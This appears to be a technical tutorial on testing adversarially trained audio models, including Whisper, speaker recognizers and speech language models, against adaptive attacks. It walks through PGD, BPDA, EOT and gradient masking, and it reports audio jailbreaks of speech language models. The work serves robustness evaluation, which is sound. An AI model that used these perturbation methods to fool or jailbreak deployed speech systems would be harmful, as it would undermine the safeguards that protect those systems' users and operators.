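# Evaluating adversarially trained audio models against adaptive attacks

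## What a robustness claim about an audio model says

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an audio signal, computed to make a model give a wrong or unsafe output. Researchers have found such perturbations for speech recognizers, which turn speech into text, speaker recognizers, which identify voices, and speech language models, which answer spoken questions in text. A common remedy is adversarial training, in which developers compute perturbations against the model as it learns and train it on the perturbed audio. They then test the model and report that it is robust.

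The reliability of a robustness claim depends on the strength of the attack used to test it. In image classification, where this research is older, many such claims have failed under stronger attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defeated all thirteen defenses it tested, which came from leading machine learning conferences. Almost all the designers had already tried attacks tailored to their own defenses, but those attacks weren't strong enough.

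### From waveform to output

A computer stores a three-second recording of someone saying "call my sister back" as a list of numbers, one for each sample of the sound. At 16,000 samples per second, the list has 48,000 numbers. In the usual 16-bit format, each is a whole number from −32,768 to 32,767, and most software divides them by 32,768 to scale them to between −1 and 1.

Most speech encoders take log-mel features rather than these raw samples. Log-mel features represent the sound in time and frequency, on a scale modeled on hearing. *Optimizing Multi-Stuttered Speech Classification* (2024) describes the steps: cutting the waveform into short overlapping windows, taking the Fourier transform of each, adding up the energy in overlapping frequency bands, and taking the logarithm. Whisper, the OpenAI speech recognizer introduced in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*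 (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), uses 80 bands and a 25-millisecond window every 10 milliseconds, so the three seconds become roughly 300 columns of 80 numbers. A neural network, the speech encoder, then turns those columns into a sequence of vectors. Whisper's encoder halves the time resolution, so it produces about 150 vectors.

The next step depends on the model's task. Whisper's decoder writes a transcript piece by piece. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) studies speaker recognizers that reduce the whole utterance to one vector, compare it with vectors stored when known speakers enrolled, and return a name or a rejection. *SpeechGuard* (Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2024) studies speech language models in which a few small layers shorten the encoder's output and pass it to a language model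 of 3 or 7 billion parameters, which answers in text.

All of these pipelines, including the log-mel step, are differentiable or close to it. Anyone who has the weights can therefore calculate the gradient, which is how much the model's error would change if each of the 48,000 samples moved slightly. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, calculated it for DeepSpeech, an earlier recognizer, from the output back through the feature computation to the raw samples. The feature step can also help the attacker. As Chen and colleagues point out, the mapping from waveform to features is not linear, so a small change in the sound can cause a large change in what the network receives.

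### The attacker's goal and the score

Against a speech recognizer the attacker may want any error at all (an untargeted attack) or one particular false transcript (a targeted attack). Testers score untargeted attacks by word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of words the recognizer substituted, deleted and inserted, and $N$ is the number of words spoken. If "call my sister back" comes out as "call my system", there is one substitution and one deletion over four words, a WER of 50%. Insertions can raise the WER above 100%. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) reports 121% in one test.

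Radford and colleagues note that word error rate (WER) penalizes harmless formatting differences, and on several datasets their text clean-up cut WER by up to half without any change to the model. A WER under attack therefore means little unless it is reported with the clean WER from the same scoring code.

In a targeted attack, a low WER means the attacker succeeded, because Olivier and Raj compare the output with the attacker's sentence. Carlini and Wagner were stricter and counted a success only when the transcript matched the chosen phrase exactly. They reached 100% success on 100 recordings, with ten target phrases each. They also doubted that untargeted attacks on speech are of much use, since a misspelled word rarely helps an adversary. That is fair from the attacker's side, but a defender should still test against untargeted attacks, because a model that withstands all of them also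 withstands the targeted ones. Tramèr and colleagues give this reason for the custom of testing defenses with untargeted attacks.

The goal of an attack on a speaker recognizer is to make it output the wrong identity. Chen and colleagues define the attack success rate as 100% minus the model's accuracy on attacked recordings. The goal of an attack on a speech language model is to get an answer where the model should refuse, and somebody has to decide what counts as an answer. Peri and colleagues used another language model as the judge and counted a reply only if it was both unsafe and relevant to the question. They included only questions that the speech model had handled safely before the attack. A looser judge would have produced a higher success rate from the same replies. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, gives the general rule that success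 rates are not directly comparable across different goals.

### How large a change

With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker could simply swap the recording for another. Every serious test therefore sets a perturbation budget. Write $x$ for the clean waveform and $\delta$ for the perturbation, so that the model receives $x + \delta$. The most common budget is an L-infinity bound, which lets no sample move by more than $\epsilon$:

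$$|\delta_i| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every sample } i$$

Papers quote $\epsilon$ on two scales. The strongest recognizer attacks in *WaveGuard* (2021), a study of defenses that transform audio to expose an attack, start from a bound of 500 or more in 16-bit units. As a fraction of full scale, 500 is

$$\frac{500}{32{,}768} \approx 0.0153$$

or about 1.5%. Going the other way, the $\epsilon$ of 0.002 that Chen and colleagues use is about 66 units.

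A second measure, the signal-to-noise ratio, compares the power of the speech with the power of the perturbation:

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the speech has a hundred times the power of the perturbation, and at 30 dB a thousand times, so a higher ratio means a quieter perturbation. Olivier and Raj treat perturbations at 20 dB as noise that a listener can tolerate and those at 30 to 40 dB as roughly imperceptible, but they warn that both thresholds are approximate.

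Carlini and Wagner compare peaks instead of power. Their relative loudness is

$$dB_x(\delta) = 20\log_{10} \max_i |\delta_i| - 20\log_{10} \max_i |x_i|$$

and it is negative whenever the perturbation peaks below the speech. Their first set of attacks averaged −31 dB, about the gap between the background hum of a quiet room and a person talking in it. For *WaveGuard*'s recordings, a perturbation that reaches the bound of 500 sits at −29.4 dB. (Measured against full scale it would be −36.3 dB. The recordings evidently peaked at a little under half of what the format allows.)

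Converting between these measures requires knowing how loud the speech was. Suppose every sample moves by the full 0.002. If the speech has a root-mean-square level of 0.05, the SNR is 28 dB. At a tenth of that level, the same $\epsilon$ gives an SNR of 8 dB, and anyone would hear the hiss. Some testers remove the ambiguity by rescaling the recordings. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, set the peak of each clean recording to 1 before attacking it.

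They also ran a control that more papers should copy, comparing random noise with computed perturbations under the same bound. With $\epsilon$ at 0.001, random noise left the WER of Whisper's base model at 5.21%, against 5.25% on clean speech, while a computed perturbation raised it to 38.46%. At 0.02, the WER was 6.14% with random noise and 95.52% with a computed perturbation. The damage comes from choosing which direction to change each audio sample, since the size of the perturbation alone has very little effect.

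### Computing the perturbation, and training against it

The standard way to choose is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the step as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\text{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The symbol $x^t$ is the perturbed waveform after $t$ steps, and $\alpha$ is the step size. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the output of a model with weights $\theta$ moves away from the correct answer $y$, and $\nabla_x L$ is its gradient with respect to the audio samples. The function $\text{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of the gradient for each sample. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations that the budget allows, and $\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}$ brings the waveform back within that budget. Under an L-infinity bound, it does this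 by clipping any sample that differs from its clean value by more than $\epsilon$ to the nearest allowed value. For a targeted attack, $y$ is the attacker's chosen sentence, and the step is taken in the direction that lowers the loss.

Prescott and colleagues start from a random point inside the budget and take 100 steps of $\epsilon/40$. Together, these steps can move a sample by up to $2.5\epsilon$, enough to cross the whole allowed range of $2\epsilon$. An attack whose steps are too few or too small can stop before it reaches anything harmful, which makes the model look more robust than it is. Peri and colleagues instead did not clip the perturbation. They stopped at the first unsafe answer and reported how loud the perturbation was by then, which averaged 62 to 68 dB below the speech.

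Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Its objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L\left(\theta, x^{(k)}+\delta, y^{(k)}\right)$$

For training recording number $k$, with waveform $x^{(k)}$ and correct answer $y^{(k)}$, the maximum is the worst loss that any allowed perturbation can cause. The sum, divided by $n$, averages this worst loss over all $n$ training recordings. The outer minimum means that training searches for weights $\theta$ that make the average small. Chen and colleagues use the same objective for speaker recognition.

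If training drove the inner maximum close to zero, no perturbation within the budget could do harm. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so developers use the highest loss that PGD finds instead. To support this substitution, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers, which led them to conjecture that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. The experiment used small image datasets and would need repeating for a speech model. Tramèr and colleagues found that a model trained against a weak attack is not robust to a stronger one.

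### Three attacks on one system

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes a scale of attacker access, from white-box, with full access to the model and its defenses, to no-box, with no direct access at all. It argues that white-box tests measure robustness most accurately. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends that testers assume the attacker knows how the defense works, just as cryptographers assume the attacker knows the algorithm. Testers may still treat random numbers as secret if the system generates new ones for each use.

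An attacker designs an adaptive attack with full knowledge of the defense and aims it at the complete defended system. Attackers can also know about a defense without using that knowledge. For example, an attack can use every weight of a recognizer and still ignore the filter in front of it. In a transferred attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a model they hold and tries it on the one they want to fool.

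An invented example shows how much the results can differ. A "recording" has two samples, (0.02, 0.01), and the correct answer for it is "stop". A toy recognizer computes the score $3x_1 - x_2$ and answers "stop" if the score is positive and "go" otherwise. As a defense, a smoothing step first replaces both samples with their average, so the full system's score is $x_1 + x_2$, or 0.03 on the clean input. A second, undefended recognizer computes $-x_1 + 4x_2$ and also answers "stop". The budget is $\epsilon = 0.02$ throughout.

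| Attack | Change to the two samples | Score where the attacker computed it | Score of the defended system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the smoothing | −0.02, +0.02 | −0.03 ("go") | 0.03 ("stop") |
| Transferred from the second recognizer | +0.02, −0.02 | −0.08 ("go") | 0.03 ("stop") |
| Adaptive, through the smoothing | −0.02, −0.02 | −0.01 ("go") | −0.01 ("go") |

The first two attacks push the samples in opposite directions, and averaging cancels the changes exactly. A tester who ran only those attacks would report complete robustness. The adaptive attack follows the gradient of $x_1 + x_2$, pushes both samples down, and succeeds with the same budget.

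When adversarial training is the only defense, the defense is in the weights, so an attack that ignores it computes the perturbation on an undefended version of the model and transfers it. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example. PGD perturbations computed on the undefended Whisper-small gave it a WER of 61.06%. The same audio mostly failed against an adversarially trained version, which had a WER of 8.69%, not far above its clean 5.72%. Measuring how well the trained version withstands PGD perturbations computed on its own weights requires a separate experiment.

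A model can also do well against transferred attacks without a defense. When Olivier and Raj transferred PGD perturbations from one ordinary recognizer to another with a different architecture, the second recognizer's WER was only 14.13%. Between recognizers that share a pretrained encoder, it was 80% or higher. Peri and colleagues jailbroke their speech language models in 93% to 97% of cases with direct attacks, but perturbations transferred among the same undefended models succeeded at most 20% of the time. Adversarial training does not close this gap between transferred and direct attacks. The robust network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, kept 64% accuracy under transferred attacks and 46% under direct ones.

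Attacking the complete system is necessary but may not be enough, because some defenses leave the attacker with missing or misleading gradients. This is called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes two standard remedies, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) and expectation over transformation (EOT).

### The five parts of a testable claim

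"Our model is robust to adversarial attacks" is not yet something that an experiment could contradict. Carlini and colleagues ask for a threat model, meaning a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Adding the system under test and the result gives five parts, which the control experiment by Prescott and colleagues can fill in:

1. **Model:** Whisper base, with nothing in front of it.
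2. **Attacker's goal:** any error in the transcript.
3. **Attacker's knowledge:** white-box, with the weights and gradients.
4. **Budget:** an L-infinity bound of 0.001, on recordings scaled to a peak of 1.
5. **Measured rate:** a WER of 38.46% under 100 steps of PGD, against 5.25% on clean speech.

If any of the first four parts changes, the fifth has to be measured again. Critics must keep to the same terms. Someone who breaks the model with a perturbation ten times larger has learned something useful about it but has not refuted the claim. Within those terms, Athalye and colleagues observe, one working attack is enough to defeat a defense, while its designer has to show that none can work. A measured attack success rate is therefore a lower bound, since a better attack than those tried may succeed more often.

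## How gradients are lost in audio systems and how testers recover them

If the gradient that PGD follows is zero, the attack stays where it started, and if the gradient is wrong, the attack moves without reliably increasing the loss. In both cases the word error rate stays low, and a tester who looks only at it will report that the model is robust. Some of these gradient failures come from the software around the model and others from the defense.

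### Which steps of feature extraction have a derivative

In Whisper, each overlapping frame of the waveform has $N = 400$ samples and a new frame starts every 160, so each sample belongs to two or three frames. The code multiplies the samples $x_n$ of a frame by a window $w_n$ that fades out at both ends, and then takes the Fourier transform:

$$X_k = \sum_{n} w_n x_n e^{-2\pi i k n/N}$$

The remaining steps turn these frequency components into features:

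| Step | Formula | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Power | $p_k = \lvert X_k\rvert^2$ | $2 w_n \,\text{Re}(\overline{X_k}\, e^{-2\pi i k n/N})$ with respect to $x_n$ |
| Mel filters | $m_j = \sum_k M_{jk}\, p_k$ | the fixed weights $M_{jk}$ |
| Logarithm | $\ell_j = \log m_j$ | $1/m_j$, if $m_j > 0$ |
| Cosine transform | $c_i = \sum_j D_{ij}\, \ell_j$ | the fixed weights $D_{ij}$ |

Whisper stops at the logarithm. Older recognizers such as DeepSpeech add the cosine transform, which gives mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). The chain rule multiplies the derivatives together:

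$$\frac{\partial c_i}{\partial x_n} = \sum_j D_{ij}\,\frac{1}{m_j}\sum_k M_{jk}\, 2 w_n\, \text{Re}\left(\overline{X_k}\, e^{-2\pi i k n/N}\right)$$

A computer can evaluate every factor, so the mathematics of MFCCs doesn't stop an attacker, and only the logarithm needs care. The power in a band grows with the square of its amplitude $a$, so the derivative of its logarithm with respect to $a$ is $2/a$. At a hundredth of the amplitude, the same small change in $a$ therefore changes the logarithm a hundred times as much. At exact digital silence every $X_k$ is zero, and the logarithm would be minus infinity, so real code puts a small floor under the power. The whole gradient is then zero. An attack that starts from a random point inside the budget avoids exact silence.

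### Gradients that stop at the edge of the framework

Frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch calculate gradients automatically, but only through operations they run themselves. Early speech systems often computed features in separate code and passed them to the network as an array of numbers, so the gradient reached that array but not the original audio. *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (2018) describes an earlier attack framework that could produce only adversarial spectrograms, not adversarial audio, for this reason.

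Attacking the features directly is a poor substitute for attacking the waveform. Neighboring frames share samples, so an arbitrary change to the features may not correspond to any waveform. Limiting how much the features change also doesn't limit how much the sound changes.

In January 2018, *Did you hear that?* described two layers of a speech recognition model as not differentiable, with no efficient way to compute a gradient through them. Its attack used no gradients and succeeded 87% of the time, changing only the 8 lowest bits of some of the 16-bit audio samples.

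Carlini and Wagner, who published their attack on DeepSpeech in the same month, got past the obstacle by rewriting the feature extraction in TensorFlow. Their public code repeats DeepSpeech's MFCC computation: a high-pass filter, frames of 512 samples, the Fourier transform, the mel filters, the logarithm and the cosine transform. They explain in a code comment that they did this to make the computation differentiable. The features stay the same, but TensorFlow can now compute gradients from them back to the audio samples.

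The recognizer's output end also has a discrete step. DeepSpeech gives a probability for every character in each of 50 frames per second, and a decoder searches for the best sentence. That search has no useful derivative, so Carlini and Wagner used CTC loss, the loss that trains the network. It is the negative logarithm of the target phrase's total probability over all the ways of spreading its characters across the frames. They adjusted the whole waveform at once, for up to 5,000 steps. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) connects this whole-waveform adjustment to DeepSpeech's recurrent design, in which the output depends on how the sound develops over time.

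Attacks using CTC loss succeeded 100% of the time, but this loss needlessly keeps raising the recognizer's confidence in characters it already transcribes as the attacker wants. Carlini and Wagner therefore tried a second loss that ignores a character once it scores higher than the alternatives. The average perturbation fell from −31 dB to −38 dB relative to the speech. These quieter perturbations were guaranteed to work only on a greedy decoder, which picks the most likely character in each frame. With beam search, which compares several candidate sentences, the transcript often came close to the target without matching it exactly. An attack can therefore use gradients through the whole network and still fail to account for the decoder.

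A software update can also remove gradient access. The instructions for Carlini and Wagner's public attack code, which warn that it is not the version used in their paper, originally said that it ran on DeepSpeech 0.4.1. Version 0.5.1 moved feature extraction into new C++ code, which would have required rewriting large parts of the attack. Later instructions cover version 0.9.3. A tester who ran the old attack on the new features could easily have mistaken the lost gradients for a defense.

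Current tools can have the same problem. The Whisper feature extractor from Hugging Face (2022) can do its calculations in PyTorch, but it takes and returns NumPy arrays, so PyTorch cannot carry gradients from the features back to the waveform. Whisper's original function can preserve gradients because it accepts and returns a PyTorch tensor, according to its documentation page, *log_mel_spectrogram*.

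### The floor under Whisper's features

Even when gradients can flow back to the waveform, Whisper's public code removes some of them. It takes the base-10 logarithm of the mel power, then raises every value more than 8 below the recording's maximum to exactly 8 below it. That difference of 8 equals 80 dB, or a factor of 10,000 in amplitude.

Suppose the highest value is 1.5. The floor is then −6.5, and a quiet cell at −7.2 becomes −6.5. If a perturbation raises that cell to −7.0, the network still receives −6.5, so the cell's own gradient is zero. Its gradient goes to the loudest cell instead, because that cell sets the floor. An attack can use this gradient to shift all the clamped cells together by changing the peak, but the gradient gives no indication that a somewhat larger change in a quiet cell would lift it above the floor and change the network's input.

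This probably matters little in most tests. By a rough calculation, if a recording peaks near full scale, random noise with $\epsilon = 0.002$ lifts most silent cells above the floor, so a random start restores their gradients. With an $\epsilon$ ten times smaller, most would stay clamped. The code also has an absolute floor at a power of $10^{-10}$, which blocks gradients in the same way and matters mainly for very quiet input.

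### Obfuscated gradients and their symptoms

The floor is an accident of preprocessing. Many proposed defenses remove useful gradients by design, and Athalye and colleagues call the result obfuscated gradients. They treat it as a special case of gradient masking, which a network can also learn during training, for instance by making its gradients point the wrong way. They distinguish three kinds:

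| Kind | What goes wrong | Example in audio | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered | The gradient is missing or incorrect | Rounding, MP3 compression | BPDA |
| Stochastic | The gradient changes with each random draw | Noise added before recognition | EOT |
| Vanishing or exploding | The gradient shrinks to nothing or grows beyond use | A denoiser that runs many steps in sequence | Rewriting the problem in other variables |

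"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine image defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, and seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The paper's new attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partially, within the threat model each defense had specified. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four defenses, to 5% and 9% for two others, and to 55% for the partially broken one.

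The remaining two defenses were forms of adversarial training. The version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy at its claimed budget, and attacks on it succeeded part of the time, as its designers had said they would. Athalye and colleagues concluded that it did not obfuscate gradients, and its original evaluation had already checked for every symptom on their list. This is good evidence for one way of training image classifiers, but an adversarially trained speech model needs its own checks for the same symptoms.

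The list has five symptoms:

- **A one-step attack beats an iterative one.** The iterative attack takes many steps and can correct its course, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, so a transferred attack that does better than a direct one shows that the direct attack is poor.
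- **An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some inputs.** Swapping the whole recording would always work, so an attack that can't reach 100% has a fault.
- **A larger budget does not help.** Every perturbation allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one, and a much larger budget should raise the success rate considerably.
- **Random search succeeds where gradients fail.** Trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget should not find a harmful perturbation that a working gradient attack misses.

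Athalye and colleagues warn that these warning signs may not catch every case. In audio, the first sign, one-step attacks outperforming iterative ones, would be especially suspicious. Carlini and Wagner found that a single step along the gradient's sign lowers the loss quickly at first as the step grows, but the loss levels off before the recognizer produces the target phrase. They attributed this to the nonlinear feature extraction and the depth of the recurrent network. One step was enough to cause untargeted errors, though iterative attacks caused them with quieter perturbations.

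Checking for the second symptom takes almost no extra work when a tester has run both transferred and direct attacks. In Peri and colleagues' results for undefended speech language models, direct attacks succeeded far more often than transferred ones, as expected when gradients are usable.

### BPDA on a rounding step

A quantizer that rounds each sample to the nearest multiple of $q$ computes

$$Q(x) = q \cdot \text{round}(x/q)$$

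Its graph is a staircase. The slope is zero on every step and undefined at the jumps, so PGD through the true derivative never moves. Backward pass differentiable approximation keeps the staircase when running the system forwards and replaces it with something smoother when calculating gradients. The simplest stand-in is the identity function, whose slope is 1. If $f$ is the recognizer's score, the tester uses

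$$\nabla_x f(Q(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u = Q(x)}$$

In other words, the tester rounds the audio, calculates the recognizer's gradient at the rounded values, and applies it to the unrounded audio.

Another invented recording has two samples, (0.020, 0.012). The defense rounds them to multiples of 0.01. The recognizer then computes the score $3u_1 - 4u_2$ from the rounded samples and answers "stop" if it is positive and "go" otherwise. The recognizer's gradient is (3, −4), so to lower the score, an attack should move the first sample down and the second up. The budget is $\epsilon = 0.006$ and each step is 0.002.

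| Steps taken | Samples | Rounded samples | Score without rounding | Score of the defended system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020, 0.012 | 0.02, 0.01 | 0.012 ("stop") | 0.02 ("stop") |
| 1 | 0.018, 0.014 | 0.02, 0.01 | −0.002 ("go") | 0.02 ("stop") |
| 2 | 0.016, 0.016 | 0.02, 0.02 | −0.016 ("go") | −0.02 ("go") |

The first step changes nothing in the defended system. The true gradient is zero there, so an attack using it would stall, but the stand-in gradient moves the input further in the same direction, and on the second step the second sample crosses a rounding boundary. The real quantizer has to stay in the forward pass, as the table also shows. A tester who left it out would see "go" after one step, stop, and then find that the perturbation fails on the real system. Athalye and colleagues report that using the stand-in on both passes made the attack completely ineffective against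 one defense and many times less effective against another.

Carlini and Wagner used the identity stand-in for MP3 compression. At each step, their code saves the perturbed recording as an MP3 file, reads it back, calculates the gradient at the decompressed audio and applies it to the original samples. They note that any single step is probably wrong, but the errors average out over many steps. The attack worked, but it needed a perturbation about 15 dB louder than without compression, or roughly 5.6 times the amplitude. Compression therefore made the attack harder, and under a fixed perturbation budget, some of that protection could remain even against a proper adaptive attack.

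The identity is a sensible stand-in only if the defense returns something close to its input. In the earlier two-sample example, using the identity for the smoothing defense gives the same attack as ignoring the smoothing, and that attack fails no matter how many steps it takes. The tester could have used the true gradient instead, since averaging is differentiable. For the same reason, Tramèr and colleagues suggest approximating only the non-differentiable part of a defense. The identity can't be applied if the output has a different length or form from the input, as codec tokens do.

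The identity is a poor approximation of rounding when the rounding step is much larger than the budget, because it gives every sample the same slope even though only samples close to a boundary can change their rounded value. A soft quantizer, a smooth curve that is steepest near the boundaries, fits better. Sometimes there is nothing to recover. With a budget of 0.001 in the example above, neither sample can reach a boundary, so the defended system really is robust on that recording.

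A poor gradient approximation can make a whole evaluation misleading. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) examines BaRT, an image defense that applies a series of random transformations. BaRT's designers reported that, under attack, it was 24 times as accurate as adversarial training, but their PGD test used approximate gradients for its many non-differentiable transformations.

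BPDA can also help with differentiable steps whose gradients are of little use. For example, a tester could apply the floor in Whisper's features as usual in the forward pass but give the clamped cells a slope of 1 in the backward pass.

### EOT and the number of random draws

Some defenses add noise or choose a transformation at random each time they receive a recording. The attacker cannot know the next draw and so looks for a perturbation that works on average. For a random transformation $t$ drawn from a distribution $T$, the goal is

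$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[L(\theta, t(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

An expectation is a weighted average, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. The tester can therefore estimate it from $K$ draws:

$$\nabla_\delta\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[L(\theta, t(x+\delta), y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_\delta L(\theta, t_k(x+\delta), y)$$

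*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced expectation over transformation to make perturbed images that still fool a classifier when the angle or viewpoint changes. The method draws new transformations at every gradient step.

The number of draws matters because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. Suppose that, for one audio sample, the gradient has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the defense's random draws. The average of $K$ independent draws has the same mean and a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{K}$. If that average is roughly normally distributed, the chance that its sign is right is

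$$P(\text{correct sign}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu\sqrt{K}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For $\mu = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$:

| Draws per step | Chance of the correct sign |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 50 | 76% |
| 150 | 89% |
| 275 | 95% |

With one draw, the attack moves each sample in the correct direction only slightly more often than chance. Over 100 PGD steps of $\epsilon/40$, correct moves outnumber wrong ones by about 8 on average, which takes a sample only a fifth of the way to the edge of the budget. With 50 draws, the surplus is about 52 steps, more than enough to reach the edge. These figures assume that the true gradient stays the same throughout. Taking more steps can partly make up for fewer draws, since errors also average out across steps. Noisier gradients require more draws, and halving $\mu$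 quadruples the number needed for the same accuracy.

*Stochastic Security* (2020) reports that attacks usually use around 10 to 30 random draws. Its own image defense, which runs each picture through many noisy update steps, needed about 150 before the average output was stable enough. The paper treats the defended classifier as the average over all random draws, so an attacker needs enough draws to estimate that average before declaring success. A single draw can make a failed perturbation look successful or a successful one look like a failure.

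In audio, Carlini and Wagner used EOT because a little random noise destroyed their quietest perturbations. Averaging over the noise produced perturbations that survived noise at −30 dB but were about 10 dB louder than the originals, or roughly three times the amplitude.

### An exploding gradient in a speech denoiser

Speech denoisers, the networks that remove background noise from calls and recordings, are a recent case of apparent robustness. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) attacked four open-source denoisers with PGD, trying to lower STOI, an automatic measure of speech intelligibility. They used a model of hearing instead of an L-infinity bound to keep the perturbation under the louder parts of the recording, with a margin of 12 dB.

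The results below compare the denoiser's output with its input. A negative number means the denoiser made the speech harder to understand.

| Denoiser | Parameters (millions) | Change in STOI under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Demucs | 33.5 | −1.08 |
| FRCRN | 10.3 | −0.99 |
| Full-SubNet+ | 8.7 | −0.49 |
| MP-SENet | 2.3 | −1.25 |

Full-SubNet+ resisted the attack much better than the other models. Its gradient set it apart, often reaching a norm of $10^{30}$ or more during the attack. Size and input format do not explain the difference, because FRCRN and MP-SENet also work on time-frequency features, and one is slightly larger and the other smaller. Schwarzer and colleagues limited the gradient's norm to 10, but the computation remained unstable. Squaring $10^{30}$ overflows single-precision arithmetic, and reducing the norm of a bad gradient does not correct its direction.

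Computing time doesn't explain the difference either. The main experiment ran every attack for about an hour, which allowed 20,000 steps against Full-SubNet+ but only 5,000 against FRCRN. When Schwarzer and colleagues repeated the attack with 5,000 steps for every model, the ranking stayed the same. They concluded that the four models' only protection came from obfuscated gradients.

They also call this protection easy to overcome, citing Athalye and colleagues, but did not test the claim. Perturbations transferred from the other three denoisers had practically no effect on Full-SubNet+, but they failed on every other model as well, so this is weak evidence about Full-SubNet+ in particular. The exploding gradient is a good reason to distrust Full-SubNet+'s score. Measuring its robustness would require an attack that uses a better-behaved stand-in for the backward pass, or a search that uses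 no gradients.

The study's test of a randomized defense has a similar gap, because the attack did not average over the defense's random noise. Adding white noise to the attacked recordings gave partial protection, but only at levels that also harmed the denoisers' normal performance. Schwarzer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the noise might find perturbations that survive it.

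## Adversarially trained speaker recognition

Unlike the denoiser study, Chen and colleagues averaged over the random draws of their defense when they attacked it. They then strengthened the attack until it stopped improving. They reported that this lowered the accuracy of their best defense from 85.50% to 60.62%, with the same network, training and perturbation budget.

### AudioNet and the 251-speaker task

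Their network, AudioNet, applies one-dimensional convolutions to filter-bank features, which record the energy in 32 frequency bands for each short frame of speech. It classifies each recording as one of the 251 speakers in its training data, 126 men and 125 women reading audiobooks. No speakers are enrolled after training, and the network cannot reject an unknown speaker. Random guessing would be right 0.4% of the time.

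The training set has 25,652 recordings, and the test set has 2,887 other recordings of the same speakers, averaging about 12 seconds. The split and the budget ($\epsilon$ = 0.002) follow *Adversarial attack and defense strategies for deep speaker recognition systems* (Jati, Hsu and colleagues, 2021). Chen and colleagues chose PGD for adversarial training because it worked better in that paper than a one-step attack. They tested only identification but expect similar results for voice login, which instead checks whether a recording matches one enrolled person closely enough.

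Ordinary training gave 99.06% accuracy on clean recordings. Adversarial training for 300 passes through the data, with every batch perturbed by ten steps of PGD (PGD-10), reduced this to 95.67%. Each perturbed recording was saved as 16-bit audio before the attack was scored, because rounding can undo a perturbation that works only in floating-point arithmetic.

### Random feature compression

Chen and colleagues also built a defense called feature compression, or FeCo, which shortens the feature sequence before the network receives it. The version they combined with adversarial training keeps one frame for every five, so a 12-second recording with about 1,200 frames ends up with 240. It works as follows:

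1. Pick 240 of the frames at random as starting centers.
2. Run k-means clustering, which assigns each frame to its nearest center, moves each center to the average of its group, and repeats.
3. Replace each group with its average and pass the averages to the network.

If $C_i$ is the $i$-th group and $a_k$ the features of frame $k$, the network receives

$$m_i = \frac{1}{|C_i|}\sum_{k \in C_i} a_k$$

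Different starting centers change the order of the averages and can also produce different groups, so FeCo scrambles the recording's time order. This would ruin a transcript, but with FeCo and adversarial training, the network still identified the speaker correctly in 97.81% of clean recordings, more than with adversarial training alone.

FeCo does little without adversarial training. Chen and colleagues first tried it on ivector-PLDA, an older statistical recognizer, with ten enrolled speakers. Accuracy under PGD was between 12.7% and 20.8%, even though the attack was not designed to account for FeCo. To combine the two defenses, they put FeCo inside AudioNet during adversarial training and averaged each PGD step over ten random draws.

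They also designed an attack specifically for FeCo. It computes a perturbed recording without the defense, then repeats each frame about five times so that FeCo's compression should restore the original sequence. The compression returned the frames almost unchanged but in the wrong order, and plain EOT worked better.

### The first results

In the first round of tests on AudioNet, the attacks on FeCo averaged over 50 draws per step. The table gives the share of speakers identified correctly.

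| Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with FeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean recordings | 99.06% | 95.67% | 97.81% |
| One gradient step | 19.61% | 75.20% | 95.06% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0% | 58.19% | 93.65% |
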